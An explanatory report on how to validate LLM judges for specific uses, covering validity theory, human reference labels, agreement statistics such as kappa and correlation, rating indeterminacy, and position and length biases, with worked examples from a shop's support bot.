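# Validating LLM judges for the decisions their scores feed

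## LLM judges, human labels and what validity means

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the outputs of other AI systems, a job people used to do. The term covers the model together with its prompt, any rubric and the scale it answers on, so changing any of these makes a different judge. Companies and researchers use judges to score chatbot replies, summaries and safety tests, often by the thousand, and then act on the scores.

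Teams normally check an LLM judge against people before acting on its scores. Human raters and the judge label the same sample of outputs, and the team counts how often their labels match. The human labels are called reference labels, and the match on individual outputs is called item-level agreement. If agreement is high, teams tend to use the judge for everything, including measuring how often a product fails, comparing two versions of it, and picking which answer a customer sees. Whether item-level agreement can justify all these uses is a question about validity, which researchers in psychology and educational testing have long debated.

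### What a judge does

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop, "My order arrived broken, can I get a refund?", and a support bot answers.

In pointwise scoring, the judge reads the question and one reply and returns a score. A reply that links to the refund form but leaves out the 30-day deadline might get 4 out of 5. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one or marks a tie. Here the reply with the deadline beats the one without it. In rubric grading, the judge checks the reply against criteria written beforehand. For this question, the criteria could be that the reply gives the deadline, requests a photo of the damage, and avoids promising money the shop won't pay. A rule then turns the results into a score, here perhaps two out of three.

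These formats can be combined freely. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes judges as typically working from a list of criteria such as correctness, relevance and coherence. G-Eval, an early system, had GPT-4 grade text by filling in forms with explicit criteria. Another format is listwise judging, in which the judge ranks a whole set of outputs.

Each format has drawbacks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Pointwise scores avoid that problem, but they can miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. In another variant, the judge grades against a correct solution. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders,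 GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but the result still shows that changing only the prompt can greatly change how a judge performs.

### Why judges replaced so much human rating

Researchers use LLM judges to save money and time. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard but also "exceptionally slow and costly". Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score an output by its similarity to a reference answer, so they are little use for a request like "write a travel post about Hawaii", which has many possible good answers.

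A comparison with people made the switch to LLM judges respectable. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected about 3,000 expert votes on chatbots' answers, and added 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. That is a good argument, as far as it goes, for treating GPT-4 as one more human rater.

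But a match rate doesn't measure whether the mismatches tend in one direction. Two human raters may disagree in scattered ways that average out over many replies, while a judge's mistakes may all push its scores the same way, and marking more replies doesn't remove that bias.

Researchers kept checking judges by agreement anyway, and thousands of papers on LLM judges followed. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) found that the field had adopted correlation with human judgment as its main test without looking closely at what the judges were being correlated with. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) described the usual workflow as choosing the criteria, tuning the prompt, scoring everything, and then reporting a correlation with some reference. They argued that this correlation captures only one aspect of validity.

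### Getting the same answer, and getting the right one

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if that answer supports the conclusion people draw from it. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the example of a bathroom scale that reads 70 kg no matter who steps on it. The scale is perfectly reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of weight.

Random error makes a judge's scores less reliable, but it is easy to reduce. A developer can set the model's temperature to zero, which removes random sampling from its output, or average the scores of several independent judges, which reduces the variance of the random error in proportion to their number. Neither method removes an error that repeats. If every judge on a panel prefers long answers, adding more judges with the same preference makes the average score more consistent but leaves the bias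 in place.

Zheng and colleagues found both kinds of error. They showed judges two very similar answers, then showed the same answers in the opposite order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell these answers apart. A developer who always used one order could rerun the judge many times, get the same verdicts and never notice the bias. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the researchers warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

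They found a clearer case of a repeating error when they tested the effect of length. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

A judge should not change its verdict when an edit leaves quality unchanged. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement that is easier to forget, which is that the judge must change its verdict when a small edit changes the quality. A judge that gives every answer the same score meets the first requirement but fails the second.

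They also found that simple predictors that read only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels across five public sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in Zheng and colleagues' own benchmark. Guessing gets half right where a label is a choice between two answers, so the bottom of that range is not impressive. The top is more worrying because a good part of a judge's agreement with people could come from favoring the same formatting, and the agreement figure would not reveal this.

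### Validity belongs to a use

In the dominant tradition of testing theory, validity belongs to the meaning people give to a score and the action they take because of it. Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that "Validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such". The phrase "a validated judge" conflicts with this view because it treats validity as a property of the judge. Messick's "score" includes any rating or summary of observed behaviour, and the thing assessed can be an object or an institution as well as a person, so his account covers a judge's verdict on a chatbot reply.

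Messick named two ways a score can go wrong. It can leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, as when a rubric for support replies checks politeness but omits the refund deadline, or it can reflect something extra, as the judges' scores did with padded lists. His most important point for LLM judges is that even plentiful general evidence about a test may not show whether the test is relevant and useful for a particular purpose, in which case someone has to collect that evidence. He held that a simple correlation between scores and a criterion could "by no means" be enough on its own.

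On Messick's account, almost any study could bear on validity, and nobody can run them all. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) offers a way to choose. Evaluators first write down the interpretive argument, Kane's term for the reasoning that leads from the score to the decision, along with its assumptions. They then collect evidence for those assumptions, starting with the most doubtful.

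For the support bot the reasoning might run like this:

1. The judge marked 10% of sampled replies as faulty.
2. The judge's mark means what trained staff mean by "faulty", and its mistakes do not distort the total.
3. The sample resembles the month's traffic.
4. So about 10% of the month's replies were faulty.
5. A failure rate of 10% is bad enough to take the bot offline.

Agreement with human raters is evidence for only part of step 2. It has no bearing on step 3, and step 5 depends on what failures cost the shop. Longer chains, in which one conclusion becomes the premise of the next, have additional problems. Kane, writing about exams decades before LLM judges, also worried about people who pick one easy kind of evidence and treat it as a complete answer. The same worry applies to the 90% agreement figure in a product launch.

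This view became part of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, which three American professional associations, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have published jointly since 1966 (NCME, *Testing Standards*). The Standards define validity as the support that evidence and theory give to interpreting scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), looking back on a century of disagreement, stressed that this definition treats interpretation and use as one idea, so validation has to ask whether a test is adequate for a specific purpose.

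The Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom rejects Messick's definition of validity. He holds that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On his view, whether a test is valid is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on what evidence anyone has collected. Critics on his side complain that Messick's definition is so broad that it covers nearly everything, including the ethics of testing. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) takes up the complaint for language models. It argues that asking whether inferences have enough support doesn't settle what "reasoning" or "morality" in a model would be, and that settling this requires a theory that ties the concept to other concepts and to things people can observe.

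The complaint is strong when a judge scores "helpfulness" or "honesty", but much weaker when the judge checks whether a reply gave the wrong deadline. Borsboom's condition is useful in either case, because Chen and colleagues' edits in effect test it by changing the quality to see whether the verdict changes. The condition isn't enough to decide between two judges whose verdicts both respond to real faults, because that choice depends on what the scores are for. A follower of Borsboom could call this a matter of usefulness and keep "validity" for the causal fact, and the choice of word matters little. This report uses "validity for a use" to mean the degree to which evidence supports interpreting and using a score in one stated way.

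### The decisions a score can feed

For the shop with the support bot, the same judge's scores might serve any of these:

- Estimating a rate. What share of last month's replies was faulty? Single mistakes matter little here if misses and false alarms balance out.
- Ranking systems. Is bot X better than bot Y? The judge can be too harsh, provided it is equally harsh to both.
- Choosing a response. The bot drafts five replies to one customer and sends the one with the highest score. The judge has to tell apart answers to the same question, so a talent for spotting which questions are hard is no help.
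- Training. The developer adjusts the bot so that its replies score higher, and the bot moves towards whatever the judge rewards. With a judge that likes padded lists, that means padded lists.
- Releasing a change. The team scores the old and new bots on stored conversations and ships the new one if the score goes up. This works only if a higher score goes with a better result for real customers.

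An agreement figure from a mixed sample of replies partly supports each of these but is not enough to establish any of them. This is true even in the simplest case, with one bot and no training.

### Two judges with the same agreement

Suppose human raters label 200 of 1,000 support replies faulty and 800 sound, and that all their labels are correct. Two LLM judges label the same replies.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
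|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies caught | 150 | 100 |
| Faulty replies missed | 50 | 100 |
| Sound replies flagged by mistake | 50 | 0 |
| Sound replies passed | 750 | 800 |
| Agreement with people | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Share reported as faulty | 20% | 10% |

Both judges agree with people 90% of the time, but A correctly puts the failure rate of the shop's bot at 20%, while B puts it at 10%. A manager who relied on B would think the bot fails half as often as it does.

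Now suppose that human staff write the replies, and a flag puts a warning on the employee's record. With A, 50 sound replies earn their writers an undeserved warning, which is one flag in every four. B gives no undeserved warnings but misses half the faults, so it is the better judge if a false accusation is the more serious mistake. If a flag instead only sends a draft to a colleague for a second look before it goes out, A is probably the better judge again, because catching 50 more bad replies is worth 50 unnecessary checks.

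Sensitivity and specificity distinguish the two judges, which agreement could not do. With "faulty" as the positive class, sensitivity is the share of faulty replies that the judge marks faulty, and specificity is the share of sound replies that it marks sound. For A, sensitivity is 150/200 = 0.75 and specificity is 750/800 = 0.9375. For B, they are 100/200 = 0.50 and 800/800 = 1.00. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for the matches expected by chance, is 0.69 for A and 0.62 for B, so it ranks A higher regardless of how the shop wants to use the flags.

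A's estimate of 20% is correct only because its 50 misses cancel its 50 false alarms, and they cancel only for this mix of replies. Suppose the shop fixes the bot and the true rate drops to 5%, while both judges keep the same sensitivity and specificity. Among 1,000 replies, 50 are now faulty and 950 are sound. A flags about 38 of the faulty replies and about 59 of the sound ones, so its estimate is 9.7%, nearly double the true rate. B flags 25 of the faulty replies and none of the sound ones, so its estimate is 2.5%, which is also wrong but closer.

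## Collecting the human labels a judge is checked against

The comparison of judges A and B assumed that every human label was correct. In practice, labels depend on whom a team asks and which answers it allows, and either choice can change which judge looks best.

### Who rates, and how many people per item

The shop could ask customers, crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) or its own support staff to label replies. A customer knows whether a reply solved her problem, but she may not know the refund deadline, so a confident reply that gets it wrong can still please her. Crowd workers cost little and can check a reply against a written policy, but they will miss whatever the policy leaves out. Support staff know the exceptions, but they cost the most and may not notice jargon that would confuse a customer.

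The right group of labelers depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Staff are the right people to label whether replies broke the shop's refund policy, but however careful they are, their labels are the wrong reference for how many customers left annoyed. Pooling labels from the two groups is usually a mistake. If customers object to 10% of replies and staff to 20%, a pooled figure of 15% describes neither group.

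People within one group disagree too. Suppose 70% of the staff would call a reply faulty. One employee picked at random gives the minority answer 30% of the time. A majority vote of three gives it 22% of the time, and a majority vote of five 16%. Extra raters don't change the label on a reply that everyone calls sound.

A team that can pay for 600 ratings could label 600 replies once or 200 replies three times. If it only wants the average rate at which the judge matches a randomly chosen employee, labeling 600 replies gives a more precise estimate, because a second rating of the same reply partly repeats the first. But with single ratings, the team can't tell how often its own staff disagree, so it can't tell whether a judge that matches 85% of labels is mediocre or as good as any employee. A reasonable compromise is to collect one rating for most replies and three or more for a random subset.

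### Which items, and who rates which

The simplest plan is to label a random sample of the traffic that the judge will score. If a team labels only the interesting replies, as teams are often tempted to do, the measured agreement between the judge and the human labels applies only to replies of that kind, such as those that led to complaints.

Who rates which item also matters. *Juggling Judging Ambiguity*, a note on rating people's performances, gives an example in which two human judges score some of the same people, so their strictness can be compared. But one group of people does task X and another does task Y. If the people on task Y score higher, they may be more able or their task may be easier, and collecting more ratings the same way won't show which. A shop makes a similar mistake if one employee labels all the old bot's replies and another labels all the new bot's. Each employee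 should label a random share of both bots' replies, with some replies labeled by both employees.

The team also has to hold back some labels for testing. If a developer edits the judge's prompt until the judge matches a set of labels, its agreement with those labels will overstate how well it matches human labels on new items. *Q: How many examples do I need for an eval?*, on the engineering site hamel.dev, suggests using 10% to 20% of the labelled items as candidate examples for the prompt, 40% to 45% for refining the judge, and the rest for one final test.

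### Answer formats and combining the answers

A yes-or-no question ("Is this reply faulty?") suits estimating a failure rate. A numeric scale gives more detail, but people use scales differently, and a strict rater's 3 may be a generous rater's 5. One remedy is to ask raters only to rank replies, since a strict and a generous rater can still agree on which of two is better. However, a ranking doesn't show whether even the top reply is good.

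Researchers have also disputed whether it is necessary to discard raters' scores and keep only the rankings. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2019) assumed raters could distort the scale arbitrarily and still constructed estimators that beat every estimator based on rankings alone. This mathematical result shows that scores can contain useful information that rankings lose, but it doesn't make a plain average of uncalibrated scores safe. A team that collects scores should at least have its raters score some of the same replies.

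The rule for combining raters' answers can affect the failure rate more than the choice of raters does. Suppose 30% of staff would object to each reply. The failure rate is 0% if "faulty" means that most of the staff object, 30% if the team averages individual ratings, and about 66% if one objection from a panel of three is enough. The rules measure different things, so the team should pick one before it looks at any judge.

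### When more than one rating is reasonable

Majority votes work well when raters occasionally make mistakes, but less well when raters disagree because the item permits more than one answer.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two causes of indeterminacy. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little information to settle on one interpretation. For example, "As I told you before, the deadline was Friday" may be rude or merely helpful, depending on earlier messages that the rater can't see. A task is vague if it doesn't make clear where to draw the line. An instruction to flag "unhelpful" replies, for instance, doesn't make clear whether to flag a correct reply that lacks a link to the refund form.

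A rater may find more than one rating of an item reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most studies nonetheless use forced choice, where the rater must select exactly one option. The alternative is a response set, where the rater selects every option that could reasonably apply.

Asking more people the forced-choice question does not show which answers each of them finds defensible. Suppose ten employees rate a reply, and six choose "sound" and four "faulty". Six may think only "sound" is defensible, and four only "faulty". Or all ten may think either answer is defensible, and four happened to pick "faulty". The forced choices are the same, but "faulty" would appear in four response sets in the first case and ten in the second. A shop that holds back any reply that more than half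 its staff could reasonably call faulty should send this reply in the first case and hold it back in the second.

The shop can reduce indeterminacy with clearer instructions, such as a rule that a missing link counts as a fault, or by showing raters the whole conversation. But Guerdan and colleagues think indeterminacy is often hard to remove completely for properties such as helpfulness and relevance, and that seems right.

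### How forced choice can make the worse judge look better

Suppose the shop tests two more judges, C and D, on 100 replies. The staff agree on every label, so the labels contain no noise.

| | Clearly sound | Borderline | Clearly faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Ratings that staff find reasonable | sound | sound, faulty | faulty |
| Staff's forced choice | sound | sound | faulty |
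| Judge C's forced choice | sound | sound | 8 faulty, 2 sound |
| Judge D's forced choice | sound | faulty | faulty |

When they have to choose one option, staff label borderline replies "sound", while D labels them "faulty". When asked for response sets, D ticks both options on these replies, as staff do. C ticks only "sound" because it doesn't detect the possible fault.

1. The team compares forced choices. C matches staff on 60 + 30 + 8 = 98 replies and D on 60 + 10 = 70.
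2. The team chooses C.
3. The shop wants to hold back every reply that could reasonably count as faulty, which here means 40 replies.
4. C's response sets include "faulty" for only 8 of them, so the shop sends 32 replies that it meant to hold. With D's response sets it would have held all 40.

C gets 68 of the 100 filtering decisions right, and D gets all 100. C puts the share of replies that could reasonably count as faulty at 8%, while D puts it at the correct 40%. D lost the comparison because of which option it tends to pick when both are acceptable, which doesn't affect the shop's filter.

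The result in this example depends on the shop's policy. If the shop wanted to hold back only the replies that staff would label faulty when made to choose, the forced-choice labels would be the right reference and C would be the better judge. The problem with forced choice is that the raters' habits determine the policy before the shop has considered it.

### What Guerdan and colleagues found

The 2025 study tested how much this matters, using 9 commercial LLMs as judges on 11 existing rating tasks, including one on the toxicity of online comments. Guerdan and colleagues ranked the judges by the usual measures of agreement with forced-choice human ratings and by measures based on response sets. They then checked how well the top judge in each ranking performed its intended task.

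In content filtering, the judge's ratings determine which outputs to allow or suppress, and a good judge's ratings lead to the same decisions as human ratings. In prevalence estimation, the judge's ratings are used to estimate the share of outputs with some property, such as toxicity, and a good judge's estimate is close to the share based on human ratings. For both jobs, the evaluator sets a cut-off proportion, and an output counts as toxic if more than that proportion of raters included "toxic" in their response sets.

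In the worst case, judges chosen by the standard forced-choice approach performed 31% worse than judges chosen by the response-set approach. In one example that Guerdan and colleagues highlight, the forced-choice ranking put the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth. They report that such reversals were common across the tasks. The measure that worked well for choosing judges took the difference, for each option, between the share of people who accepted it and the share of the judge's ratings that accepted it, then averaged the squares of these differences.

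The study's weak point is its human data. The people who rated the toxicity dataset years ago gave only forced choices, while an LLM can easily be asked the same question in both formats. The researchers therefore had to model how often a person who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and to vary that assumption, which partly determines the exact size of the loss. The mechanism looks more secure, since the judges resolved unclear items differently from one another under forced choice, and people can't have matched all of them.

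It is also uncertain how much effort response sets require from raters. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that they may save effort on simple questions, because the rater no longer has to settle on a single answer, but may take longer when there are many options. They also argue that response sets collected in haste can still be used to rank judges well, since human errors affect the comparison for every judge. This is plausible if the errors are scattered, but if hurried raters overlook faults in long replies and one judge does too, the errors favour that judge.

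A team with old forced-choice data doesn't have to start again. According to Guerdan and colleagues, about 100 items rated in both formats are enough to reconstruct the rest reasonably well. If the team can't collect those ratings, it can rank its judges under several assumptions about the missing answers and check whether the top judge changes. If neither is practical, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of human answers with the distribution of the judge's answers, rather than comparing single verdicts.

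### How many labels, and of what

Suppose staff label 200 randomly chosen replies and the judge matches their labels on 180, or 90%. The usual approximate 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* items is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.042, so the agreement rate is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way.

Suppose that only 40 of the 200 replies are faulty and the judge catches 30 of them. With "faulty" as the positive class, its sensitivity is 75%. Because *n* is now 40, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/40) = 0.134, or about 13 points. The judge may miss anywhere from about one fault in eight to three in eight, and a team that looks only at the 4-point margin on agreement will not notice this uncertainty. Narrowing the sensitivity margin to 5 points would take about 290 faulty replies, so the team would have to label roughly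 1,450 replies chosen at random.

Hamel.dev recommends 30 to 50 passing and 30 to 50 failing examples in the final test. With that many examples, a measured sensitivity of 75% has a margin of error of plus or minus 12 to 16 percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a bad judge but not to choose between two decent ones.

Which labels to collect depends on the decision. A team that wants to catch dangerous replies needs many faulty examples to measure the judge's sensitivity. A team that wants to estimate a low failure rate may need more examples of sound replies. If 5% of replies are faulty, then 1,000 replies contain 50 faulty and 950 sound. An error of 5 percentage points in the judge's sensitivity changes the expected number of flags by 2.5, while the same error in its specificity changes it by 47.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity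 and specificity separately from human-labelled items and uses them to correct the judge's total. It also gives an adaptive rule for dividing the labels to narrow the final interval.

When faults are rare, staff labeling a random sample spend most of their time on sound replies. The team can use the judge's flags to find likely faults, provided it corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 replies. Staff label 100 flagged replies and find 75 faulty, then label 100 unflagged ones and find 5 faulty. Within the sample, the judge flagged 75 of 80 faults, a sensitivity of 94%. But each flagged reply in the sample represents 10 replies, and each unflagged one represents 90. Across all 10,000 replies, the judge therefore flagged an estimated 750 faults and missed 450, a sensitivity of about 63%.

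Even that estimate is imprecise because it depends on only five missed faults. Five in 100 is compatible with a true fault rate of about 2% to 11% among the replies the judge passed, and over that range the judge's sensitivity falls from about 80% to 43%. In this case, the team should use its next hundred labels on replies the judge passed.

Other decisions need different samples. To compare two bots, staff must label replies from both, since the judge may make more mistakes on one bot's replies. To check whether the judge can pick the best of five drafts, they must label several drafts for each customer message. Two hundred labels might cover only 40 messages. Because drafts for one message tend to share faults, those labels usually give a less precise estimate of overall agreement than labels on 200 separate conversations.

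### Reference labels from a stronger model

Human labels are expensive, so a team may use a stronger model to produce the reference labels instead. The stronger model can label thousands of replies in an afternoon, including enough rare cases to expose an obviously broken prompt. If the team only wants to know whether a cheap judge reproduces the stronger model's verdicts, that model's labels are the right reference.

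Agreement between a cheap judge and a stronger model does not by itself show that either is right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies are faulty. The stronger model flags 140 of them, the cheap judge flags 130 of those 140, and neither has any false alarms. The two models agree on 99% of replies, and the judge's sensitivity is 93% when measured against the stronger model, but its real sensitivity is 130/200, or 65%.

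Teams often reduce labeling work by having people review only the replies on which the two models disagree. In this example, people would review 10 replies and never see the 60 faults that both models missed. A random sample of 100 replies that both models passed would turn up about seven of those faults.

Checking the stronger model against people separately gives only limited assurance about the judge. Suppose the stronger model agrees with people on 90% of yes-or-no items, and the judge agrees with the stronger model on 95% of the same items. The judge could then disagree with people on as few as 5% of items (10% − 5%) or as many as 15% (10% + 5%), so its agreement with people is between 85% and 95%. If 5% of replies are faulty, even a judge that passed every reply could produce these figures, provided the stronger model missed all the faults and flagged an equal number of sound replies.

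A test against model-made labels also can't show that a new judge is better than the reference model, because each fault that only the new judge catches is counted as its mistake.

The reference may also be unstable. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges were inconsistent when they scored the same material again. Repeated runs can average out that variation, but they can't correct the 60 shared misses.

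## Measuring agreement with people item by item

Once staff and a judge have labelled the same replies, the shop needs a number for how well their labels agree. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists many that researchers use: plain percentages, several statistics that correct for chance, and three kinds of correlation. These measures can rank the same judges differently.

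### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, the share of matching labels, makes a judge look better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. If staff mark 20% of replies as faulty, a judge that passes every reply agrees with them 80% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It estimates how often two raters would match if each kept their own overall rate of flagging but handed out the flags at random:

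κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Judge A and the staff each flagged 20% of replies. By chance they would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of replies and both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so *p*ₑ is 0.68 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69. Judge B flagged 10%, which makes *p*ₑ 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 and kappa 0.16/0.26 = 0.62. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of zero.

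But kappa still depends on the mix of replies. Suppose again that the shop fixes its bot so that only 5% of replies are faulty, and both judges keep the same sensitivity and specificity.

| | Agreement at 20% faulty | Kappa at 20% faulty | Agreement at 5% faulty | Kappa at 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 0.69 | 93% | 0.48 |
| Judge B | 90% | 0.62 | 97.5% | 0.66 |

Neither judge has changed, but B now has the higher kappa. Because the bot improved, A's kappa has dropped from "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) to "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) on a popular scale.

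Kappa also doesn't show which way the errors go. In a sample of 500 faulty and 500 sound replies, one judge might err only by passing 100 faulty replies, and another only by flagging 100 sound ones. Both would have a kappa of 0.80, but the failure rate would be 40% by the first judge's labels and 60% by the second's.

### Correlation

When people and the judge give scores, researchers often report a correlation, which measures how closely their scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation divides the covariance of the scores by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations use only the order of the scores.

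A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's scores without ever matching them. Suppose a shop's staff score five of its chatbot's replies 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores each reply one point lower. The correlation is 1, but the staff's average is 3.4 and the judge's is 2.4. If the shop takes the chatbot offline when the average falls below 3, it would do so based on the judge's scores but not the staff's.

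An LLM judge's scores can correlate strongly with human scores without agreeing closely with them. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 LLM judges and three people per item score 1,994 answers by comparing each with a correct answer. Thirty-six judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but nine of them did not match the human scores well enough to pass a second test. That test compared the judge's kappa with individual people to the people's kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801. The test is rough because it estimates the normal spread among people from only three pairs of raters, so a narrow pass or fail means little.

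### Whether a judge can replace a rater

What counts as good agreement depends on how often the raters agree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore use the human raters themselves as the pass mark. Their test works like this:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample, typically of 50 to 100 items.
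2. The team leaves out one person, say Ana. For each item, it checks how well the judge's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well Ana's does.
3. It counts the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. It subtracts an allowance, ε, from Ana's share because people cost more than a judge. A t-test then checks whether the judge's share is significantly larger than what remains.
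5. It repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 replies the judge matches Ana's colleagues better than she does on 12, worse on 15, and equally well on 73. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 85% and Ana's is 88%. Calderon and colleagues used an ε of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. At 0.2 the judge passes the test against Ana (p below 0.001), and at 0.1 it doesn't (p about 0.09).

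So with the same labels, the judge is more likely to pass if Ana counts as an expert. This makes sense for saving money, since an expert's hour is expensive, but teams often hire experts because mistakes are expensive too. Given enough items, a judge could still pass if it lost to an expert on nearly 20 more items in every hundred than it won. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for the price, which is a weaker claim than being as good as the person.

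Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, no model passed on SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, or on MT-Bench, the benchmark on which GPT-4's 80% agreement first made LLM judges credible. The MT-Bench result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the sample had only 120 comparisons with about two raters each, and judges rarely pass the test when the raters disagree a lot. Results also depended on the prompt and the criterion. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval, and on photos of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but they struggled with shape.

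The original test needs the same people to label every item, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much agreement within the panel falls. By default, it lets disagreement grow by at most 10%. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. When each judge used its best prompt, they passed in 95, still less than half, so replacing human raters is not yet routinely justified.

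Both tests treat what most raters think as the target. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under their test always returns the majority vote. If the shop's staff all overlook the same fault, a judge that also overlooks it is scored as correct. Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

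In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026, on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which chatbot answers people preferred. JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness in areas such as maths and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues interpret the gap as how much raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is.

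Chance can't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa, though. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because the judge chooses between answer A, answer B and a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had 84.9% raw agreement with people. With chance agreement at one third, its kappa would be about 0.77, but they report 0.51. They probably left out pairs that people called a tie when they computed raw agreement, but kept them for kappa. If so, much of the gap comes from judges picking a winner where people saw none. A team that reports both figures should compute them on the same items.

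The comparison between judges is more reliable because Norman and colleagues computed every kappa on a given benchmark in the same way. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th and 5th. The rankings differ partly because the judges' kappas are so close together on MT-Bench, where all 21 fall within a 14-point range, compared with a 60-point range on JudgeBench.

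On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, they had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46, so almost two years of progress on JudgeBench came with no visible improvement on MT-Bench. A shop that wants a judge to catch wrong refund deadlines would learn little from a preference benchmark. These figures may understate what some of the models can do, because Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison even.

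### Position and length

Norman and colleagues also ran judges several times on the same pairs and showed every pair in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favoured the answer shown first.

Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most repeatable judge tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 across repeated runs. It also had the worst position bias, at 0.192. Swapping the order of the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

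A low average bias can also be misleading. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, but swapping the answers still changed 18% of its verdicts. If a judge favors the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, these preferences cancel out in the average. Some of the changes were probably due to instability, since MiniMax was also less repeatable than most judges. Either way, a team should show the judge each pair in both orders, report how often the verdict changes, and treat the pairs where it changes as undecided.

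Length bias seems much weaker than in some early judges, which nearly always preferred padded lists. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues caution that they used one prompt and one measure of the bias. A correlation across ordinary answers also mixes the effects of length and quality. If the longer answers in a set tend to be worse, a judge that favors padding can still show a correlation near zero.

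Padding a fixed answer avoids that problem, but it is hard to do without changing the meaning. Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with phrases meant as filler, such as "as is well known". Human readers often thought, correctly, that the padded sentence claimed more than the original. Even after the researchers filtered out such phrases, the readers disagreed too much about the longer versions, so the researchers dropped length from their tests of harmless edits.

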